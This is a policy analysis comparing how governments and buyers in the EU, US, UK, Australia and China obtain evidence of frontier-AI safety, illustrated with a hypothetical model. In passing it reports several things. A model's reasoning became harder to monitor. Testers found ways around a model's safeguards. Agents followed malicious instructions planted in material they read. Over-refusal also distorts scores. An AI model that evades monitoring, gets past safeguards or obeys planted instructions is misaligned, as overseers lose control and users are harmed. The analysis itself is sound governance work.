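For example, suppose Heron is given 100 dangerous tasks and completes 40, fails 25 and refuses 35. Its score is 40 percent if the company counts refusals as failures, about 62 percent if it leaves them out, and 75 percent if it counts them as successes. With a threshold of 70 percent, only the last method would trigger stronger safeguards, although Heron's answers are the same in every case.

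To avoid refusals, Anthropic measured several of its biology scores on its helpful-only model. An official who compared those scores with OpenAI's without knowing this could easily misjudge which model was more dangerous.

OpenAI's method is the cautious choice for a single release because it is more likely to overstate a model's abilities than to miss them. But it can make tests less informative over time. A model that refused almost everything would score close to 100 percent regardless of its abilities, so its developer would learn little about whether the next model was more capable. An alarming score would also be easier to dismiss if most of it came from refusals.

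The example supports Martino Lena's claim that developers' choices can affect whether a model appears safe. It is weaker evidence that regulators can't see those choices. OpenAI disclosed its scoring rule in a public document, and she agrees that the rule is defensible. The AI Office could also use Article 91 to demand an explanation, if it knew what to ask. Some of the uncertainty is technical after all, because OpenAI would get a better measure of the model's ability if it tested a version of Astra that didn't refuse.

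Her case is stronger on monitoring. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much oversight OpenAI had lost, but could not determine whether that loss was acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep an organised public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Developers would record what they decided at each point and the principles behind it. The AI Office could compare companies, notice outliers and challenge their reasons, but it would not prescribe the decisions.

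There is a good case for letting developers choose their own methods while the science is young. They usually know their models best, and the law could keep requiring a test long after researchers had found it unreliable. If the EU had written Anthropic's DNA-screening test into law, for example, the company might have had to keep running it even though its grader was unreliable.

But this is mainly an argument against official tests, and the taxonomy would let developers choose the test. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology moves so quickly. A better objection is that companies might fill in the list with stock phrases and give less thought to important decisions that weren't on it. The AI Office would have to keep revising the list, which would take time from a small staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members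 of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the office's safety unit at just over 40 people.

A short taxonomy of evaluation choices still seems worth trying, starting with those that can move a model across a threshold. For refusals, developers could report completed, failed and refused tasks separately, so that officials could calculate the score with or without counting refusals as failures. This would take little work and would not require every developer to use the same method.

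The AI Office could not tell from disclosure alone whether the numbers were right. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, warn that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and claims about computing power. The Commission already has the legal power to check test results under Article 92, but it has not announced an evaluation of any model.

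## How do the US federal government, the UK, Australia and China obtain safety evidence?

Government teams in the United States and the United Kingdom have tested new models before release, but no law requires developers to provide them, which is roughly the opposite of the EU's position. China requires a safety assessment before a chatbot opens to the public, and it sets pass marks. A proposed law in Australia would require independent evaluation.

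### What the American order asks for

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order instructs federal agencies to measure this ability in new models and to design a voluntary framework for developers to share such models with the government early.

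The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order is much narrower than the laws in California and the EU. If Heron were excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking, the order would not cover it.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so it may go on sale to the public much later. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

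Just Security, another legal publication, notes that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. Press coverage suggests that officials would use the time to find and fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. The rest of the order fits this explanation. It creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches, and it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defences.

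For that purpose, a month with the model may be more useful than a long evaluation report. But the order does not call for tests of whether a model deceives its users or helps them make a biological weapon. Labelling a model "covered" also triggers no safeguards. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but need not publish them.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had floated a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out such a system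 but still creates the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

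### Testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models well before the order. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published joint test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

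CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, so it could examine Heron's virology skills even though the executive order would not cover them. But Heron's developer would have to agree, because CAISI cannot compel a company to provide a model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. CAISI is also responsible for promoting American AI, so it isn't a neutral judge between the two countries' products. But other researchers can repeat the tests on the same weights, which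 they can't do with an unreleased American model.

The executive order gives CAISI little formal authority. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies that the designers of the process must consult.

### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, calls the federal arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published his full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

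His evidence comes mostly from the five weeks after the order. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the models became unavailable to Americans too. Two weeks later, OpenAI was planning an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

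Conner argues that a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product will not treat the next request as optional. The GPT-5.6 case supports him, since officials influenced who could use the model and when, as a licensing authority would. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are quite different from Conner's, reaches the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

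The argument has two weaknesses. First, the government used export controls, a separate legal power that it would have had without the order, so the threat to developers doesn't depend on the framework and repealing the order would not remove it. Second, fear can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. According to Lawfare, the company promised early access within days of the order's signing. Developers also have ordinary reasons to take part. Jenner & Block, a law firm, notes in *New AI Executive Order* that a company that declined testing could face criticism if its model later proved harmful.

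Conner also writes that the president now sets the standards that models must meet. This claim is harder to verify because the framework is secret. Officials may have a demanding standard or may be deciding case by case.

"Licensing" still seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. In some ways a formal licence would be better for developers, since it would normally come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define the power and add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those protections would be worth having even if every decision so far had been correct, because outsiders currently cannot check whether the decisions were correct.

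The arrangement also affects what evidence developers produce. A company in OpenAI's position has a strong reason to satisfy officials in private, but the order gives it no reason to share the test results with anyone else.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Several bills would replace this arrangement with a statute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part and hand over information on request, including model weights. They could not deploy a model until they had complied, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, much heavier than the fines under SB 53. However, the bill does not set a score that a model must reach.

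Two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to address some of the problems Conner describes, according to the Center for American Progress. None of the three bills has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Federal politicians have put at least as much effort into stopping the states from regulating AI. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and National Law Review described enforcing a ban on state AI laws without an act of Congress as "a legal nightmare". California's SB 53 is still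 in force.

The federal order requires none of the public disclosures that SB 53 does. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their disclosure rules, the public would probably know less about new models, though federal officials might know as much as before.

### Britain's access to new models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the same debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another member said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Voluntary access can therefore produce evidence that a developer might not welcome.

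But a developer can withdraw that access, and a foreign government can ask the developer to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. It was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

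Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

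*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that AISI regained access 17 days after the Politico report. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so the full interruption lasted at least a month, long enough for AISI to miss the whole period in which a test could influence a release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow, set requirements for evaluating AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on problems such as tracing what AI agents have done. Several other national institutes already use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. The suggestions are sensible ways to use the institute's staff, but none of them would have let it test Mythos 5.1, and a private British testing company could not have tested the model either.

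A legal right to access would help more, though it might not have been enough in this case either. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so Britain's main leverage is access to its own market. A law requiring testing before a model is sold in Britain would probably not have applied, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. A broader law could have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments.

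### What the Commons committee found

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI in October 2026. At the first hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

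The committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), on November 18. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that the institute is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee found that voluntary cooperation gives the UK no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will learn about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI's assessment is worse than the company's own.

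The report identifies ten gaps. Three of them concern evidence directly:

- AISI has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.

Closing only one of these gaps would solve only part of the problem. If AISI had a right to test Heron but the developer had no duty to supply evidence, AISI would have to find every danger itself, perhaps in a few weeks. Officials would have to trust the developer's results if it had to supply evidence but AISI could not test the model. EU law includes both a right to test and a duty to supply evidence.

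The UK also has no official definition of acceptable risk, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. AISI could report that Heron gives a novice substantial help with a virus, but without a definition of acceptable risk, ministers would have no agreed basis for deciding whether that was too much. The committee says the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should make such decisions, not companies.

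To close the gaps, the committee says five measures may be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

It recommends that the government publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The duty to prevent harm would probably change developers' behaviour the most. Under SB 53, a company can comply by describing its precautions and following them. A company with a duty to prevent harm might also have to defend the precautions themselves, and its test results would be an obvious source of evidence.

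The government has not yet published a formal reply, which by convention is due within two months of the report. Its earlier position was noncommittal. On September 23, the AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further when Byrne and other MPs questioned him on November 30. He quoted a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute called this highly uncertain. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. The verifiers might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne,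 2026).

Byrne said these principles echoed many of those in the committee's report, and the second and third closely match its concerns about evidence. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and they do not commit his government to a law. An expert working inside Anthropic at the company's invitation would have better access than AISI had to Mythos 5.1, but no more power to insist on it.

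### Australia's proposed evaluation law

In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten guardrails for high-risk AI and advanced general-purpose models. These would have required developers to test their models and complete a conformity assessment, which they could have done themselves in some cases. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

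The law now under discussion would make independent evaluation mandatory. This would be stricter than the 2024 proposal, because self-assessment alone would not meet the requirement. Much would still depend on who chose and paid the evaluator. If Heron's developer could choose from several firms, it might pick the one with the easiest tests, and an evaluator that wanted more work would have a reason to be lenient. The law would also need to settle whether evaluation came before release and what happened after a bad result. Otherwise, Australia could obtain an independent report that Heron was dangerous and have no clear power to act on it.

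### China's tests before public launch

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required safety assessments for public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general-purpose chatbots. Before launch, the provider assesses its service and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the material and may question the model themselves. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt.

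A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and replaced a 2024 technical document as the main reference. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a provider that needs the regulator's acceptance has little reason to ignore it.

The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of personal and commercial rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider builds three banks of test questions and draws a random sample from each.

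| Test bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

If Heron's developer wanted to launch it in China and used the smallest permitted samples, Heron could give up to 100 unacceptable answers on the first test. It would have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and could refuse no more than 15 of the 300 legitimate ones. The last test prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't avoid every sensitive subject.

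California, the EU, the US federal government and the UK have no fixed pass marks like these. Fixed pass marks make the rules more predictable for companies and make it harder for officials to accept a weak result without explanation. The separate tests for refusals also avoid the ambiguity that refusals caused in GPT-6 Astra's scores.

The standard fixes the size of each question bank and the risks it must cover, but the provider writes the questions. A provider could make the test easier to pass by writing easy ones, although officials' own questions might expose this. Every failure also counts equally against the 90 percent mark, so a slightly biased answer counts the same as instructions for serious violence.

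The tests also differ from the dangerous-capability evaluations that Anthropic and AISI run because they check whether a service's answers are acceptable, which makes them closest to a safeguard evaluation. A model could pass by refusing obvious questions about viruses, even if an expert with a good jailbreak could still get substantial help from it. Many of the 31 risks reflect the Chinese government's political priorities.

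### How the four approaches compare

| Country | Legal force | Timing | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, but officials have also used export controls | Up to 30 days before a covered model goes to trusted partners | Federal agencies, including CAISI under its own agreements | Officials and the developer; CAISI publishes some results |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Usually before release, if the developer agrees | AISI | AISI and the developer; AISI publishes some results |
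| Australia | Mandatory if the proposal becomes law | Depends on the final law | Independent evaluators | Depends on the final law |
| China | Mandatory for many public services | Before public launch | The provider or a firm it hires, followed by official review | The regulator; the public sees a list of accepted services |

China has the strongest legal requirement, but providers do much of the testing themselves. AISI and CAISI have the expertise to look for dangers that developers missed, but they depend on developers for access to closed models. Australia's proposal would combine a legal requirement with independent testers, which neither Britain nor the United States does now.

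Governments can also differ in how much they influence a release even when their systems have the same legal force. The US order and the British system are both voluntary, but US officials delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by 12 days, while British officials could not obtain Mythos 5.1. The difference comes from the US government's other powers over companies on its territory, which an administration could equally use to restrict a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

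## What proof of safety do government and business customers ask for?

The US government's new contract clause for AI lets agencies test a product and requires vendors to warn them when it gets worse, but it does not make a safety evaluation a condition of sale. Business customers can ask for completed questionnaires, certificates and insurance. Most of these concern how a company manages AI, not what its model could do if misused. In 2026, the US Department of War excluded a supplier that had refused to remove limits on military use.

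### What the federal clause gives the buyer

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation.

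The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause would apply if a software company sold a federal health agency a document assistant built on Heron, but not if an accounting firm's staff used Heron only for the firm's own paperwork.

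The agency could run automated tests of the assistant's safety, truthfulness, bias and anything else it chose. It could test the product as configured for its own staff, and the software company would have to make its best efforts to provide the tools, as the technology blog Law Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. These tests are useful because Heron's system card wouldn't show whether the assistant invents drug doses when it summarises the agency's files.

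GSA's June draft also let agencies test without warning and without disclosing their benchmarks beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also makes a mistaken result harder to challenge. The draft didn't require agencies to test, so an agency with no AI specialists might never do it.

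The software company must tell the agency within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the assistant's guardrails, makes its answers less truthful or increases bias. Law Zava adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and what negative effects it found. This notice is the closest the clause comes to requiring an evaluation report. But the company might not identify a change until the agency has been using the weakened product for weeks, and a company that tests rarely will have little to report.

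Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. For AI agents, the vendor must supply a summary of recorded steps, such as which sources the system consulted and which model handled each request. Under the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it might show that an agent deleted a file but not why.

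The agency can suspend use of the assistant at any time. If it ends the contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay up to 25 percent of the affected order's value toward removing the system. The vendor must report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The software company must pass the clause on to any subcontractor that develops, deploys or operates the model and handles government data. It must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors and keep evidence that it did, such as their signed statements. If the assistant sends the agency's documents to Heron's developer, the developer takes on these duties too. But if the software company runs a downloaded copy of Heron on its own servers, the developer never receives the data and has no duties to the agency under the clause.

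None of these terms requires anyone to publish a safety evaluation, or to show before the sale that Heron can't help someone make a weapon. The agency's clearest right to a vendor's test methods concerns politics: contractors must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Those principles come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", the term used in its title.

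Customers have much weaker reasons than regulators to pay for evidence about catastrophic risk. An agency that buys a document assistant has to worry about leaks, errors and sudden changes. If Heron helped a stranger grow a virus, the harm would fall on the public, whether or not the agency had bought Heron.

### How the clause changed

GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. Several of the terms changed substantially.

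| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Ban on components that foreign entities made or controlled | Preference for models from US companies | Some limits remain, but vendors need not pass them on to suppliers of fully open models |
| Political neutrality | Binding "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
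| Suspension of use | When the product broke the rules | Until the vendor fixed performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's removal costs after termination for cause | "Reasonable" costs | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The March draft could also have made some safeguards a breach of contract. It would have barred contractors from refusing to produce outputs because of their own discretionary policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. If Heron's developer had blocked detailed virology questions as a precaution, an agency could have argued that the filter broke this rule. The draft also gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that licence in June, according to the same firm's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

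The final clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it. Its effect on safety filters will depend on whether a filter conflicts with a specific term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that even the milder language on accuracy gives an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", but he considered the final version much better than the drafts.

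Companies objected mainly to being responsible for things they couldn't control. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for a model it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the publisher of a free, downloadable model might never deal with the government or see its data, and so could not meet the obligations. The rule would in effect shut such models out of federal contracts.

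Both complaints are reasonable, and GSA largely accepted Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data". That works well for privacy, because the company holding the data is the one that can leak it, but less well for safety. The company that trained a downloaded model knows most about its dangerous abilities, but under this rule it has no duty to tell the agency about them.

### OpenAI's proposal to restrict purchases

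In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a much stronger condition in a blueprint for federal legislation. Agencies would have to ban frontier systems from government-owned devices unless they had undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". Agencies also could not buy products that relied on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards.

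Elsewhere, the blueprint lists the severe risks that developers should evaluate: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. If the recognised evaluation covered the same list, the health agency could not use its document assistant until someone had tested Heron for these risks. The government would then use its spending to obtain evidence that protects everyone, making up for ordinary customers' lack of interest in catastrophic risk.

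Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the purchasing provision "very reasonable at face-value" and one of the more enforceable in the document, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority to restrict them. But she objects that there is no recognised evaluation for agencies to require. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-accelerating AI research, and even tests for cyber and biological risks lack a common method. OpenAI would leave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring.

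The objection is strong for loss of control, where an official evaluation could give agencies unwarranted confidence. It is weaker for hacking and biological weapons, because CAISI and its British counterpart already test for both and developers publish their own results. Those tests are imperfect, but a buyer doesn't need scientific agreement to make them a condition of purchase. GSA could name the tests it accepts for these two risks, revise the list every few months, and add other risks when the methods for testing them improve.

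A bigger weakness is that the proposed ban depends on whether a model has been evaluated, not on the result. Agencies could apparently still buy Heron even if it did alarmingly well on the virology tests. The rest of the blueprint is similarly lenient. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

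The purchasing ban might have more force than that release rule. If CAISI ran late, a developer could sell Heron to the public, but agencies would presumably have to wait for the evaluation. Khan warns that such a system could mean buying from "a short list of incumbents". OpenAI, which already has a testing agreement with CAISI, would probably be on the list. Congress could reduce this risk by funding enough testers to evaluate newcomers promptly. GSA's final clause, issued almost four months after the blueprint, contains no purchasing ban.

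### What businesses ask for

The blog Law Zava recommends that private companies copy parts of the GSA clause into their own contracts, though few have the government's bargaining power. Its main advice is to secure time to test a replacement model on the company's own work, using test cases the vendor doesn't control. Anthropic, for instance, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire an older Claude model on November 30, 2026. A customer that couldn't test the successor properly in that time would lose its old model without knowing whether the new one worked. This is one writer's advice and doesn't show that many companies negotiate such terms.

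Large companies commonly send a questionnaire to a software supplier before they buy, and industry bodies provide material for the questions. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* recommends audit policies that cover training data selection and model validation and testing. A questionnaire can reveal that a supplier has no testing programme, but it is poor at separating good programmes from bad ones. If a hospital asked whether Heron's developer tests its models before release, the developer could truthfully answer yes because of the biology benchmark.

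Certification adds an outside check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. An independent body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. The standard doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if only one of their models could help someone make a virus. The hospital would learn that Heron's developer has a process for managing risk, but would have to look for the results elsewhere, such as in the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

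AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, is closer to an evaluation because certification involves repeated technical tests of the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. These two businesses have conflicting incentives, because a certifier benefits when more products pass, while an insurer loses money when a product it approved leads to a claim. The tests are likely to be more trustworthy if whoever sets them also bears a substantial share of the losses.

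Insurers could charge less to cover AI systems that do well in safety tests. They can also refuse to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A hospital with a blanket exclusion would gain nothing from showing its insurer an excellent evaluation of Heron. Specialist policies give the hospital more reason to collect evidence, since an insurer may want to assess a system before covering it.

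Even then, the insurer mainly needs to know about claims it might have to pay. It would care a great deal about a chatbot that gives patients wrong doses every week. A catastrophe could cost far more than the policy's limit, but the insurer would pay only up to that limit. Insurance is therefore more likely to produce good evidence about frequent, moderate harms than about the rare disasters that frontier AI laws address.

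It is also hard to tell how much this evidence affects a company's choice between two models. Few executives would say in a survey that safety is unimportant, and firms that sell safety products have a reason to commission surveys that show strong demand. A completed questionnaire may be a formality with no effect on the choice. Buyers' priorities are easier to see when a safety restriction conflicts with something else they want.

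### The Department of War and Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

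In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline from a later court opinion.

Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either and that such surveillance is illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported. But he also said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic replied that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing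 the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Anthropic refused the term on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. GSA's March draft, which contained its own "any lawful" licence, came out soon after this break.

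Anthropic sued, and two courts have disagreed about parallel designations of the company as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" and found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

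On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The Defense Department has not waited for a decision. In September it was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

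The dispute is good evidence that an important customer can treat a safety restriction as a defect, but weaker evidence that the department doesn't want proof of safety. A usage limit sets what a vendor will allow, while an evaluation measures what a model does, so a buyer could reasonably want plenty of testing and no vendor veto. Tests could help settle the department's stated worry that Claude might fail during an operation.

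The appeals court's ruling could still make vendors less candid. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that a vendor that openly and honestly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law was written to address, according to ABC News. If the majority's view stands, a developer that states openly what its model will refuse to do gives the department a reason to exclude it, while a rival with the same filters and vaguer documents might keep its contract.

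## Does the public want proof of safety before release?

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities said AI companies should have to test their systems, or prove them safe, before release. Support stays high when a question mentions slower progress, and most voters still prefer stricter rules when a question mentions losing the lead to China. It is less clear how much people would give up for evidence of safety, or whether the issue affects their votes. All the polls below are American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

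### What the polls found

When Gallup asked US adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government, 80 percent chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of demand for safety testing than it may seem. The question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about hackers stealing medical records would have chosen the same answer. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep.

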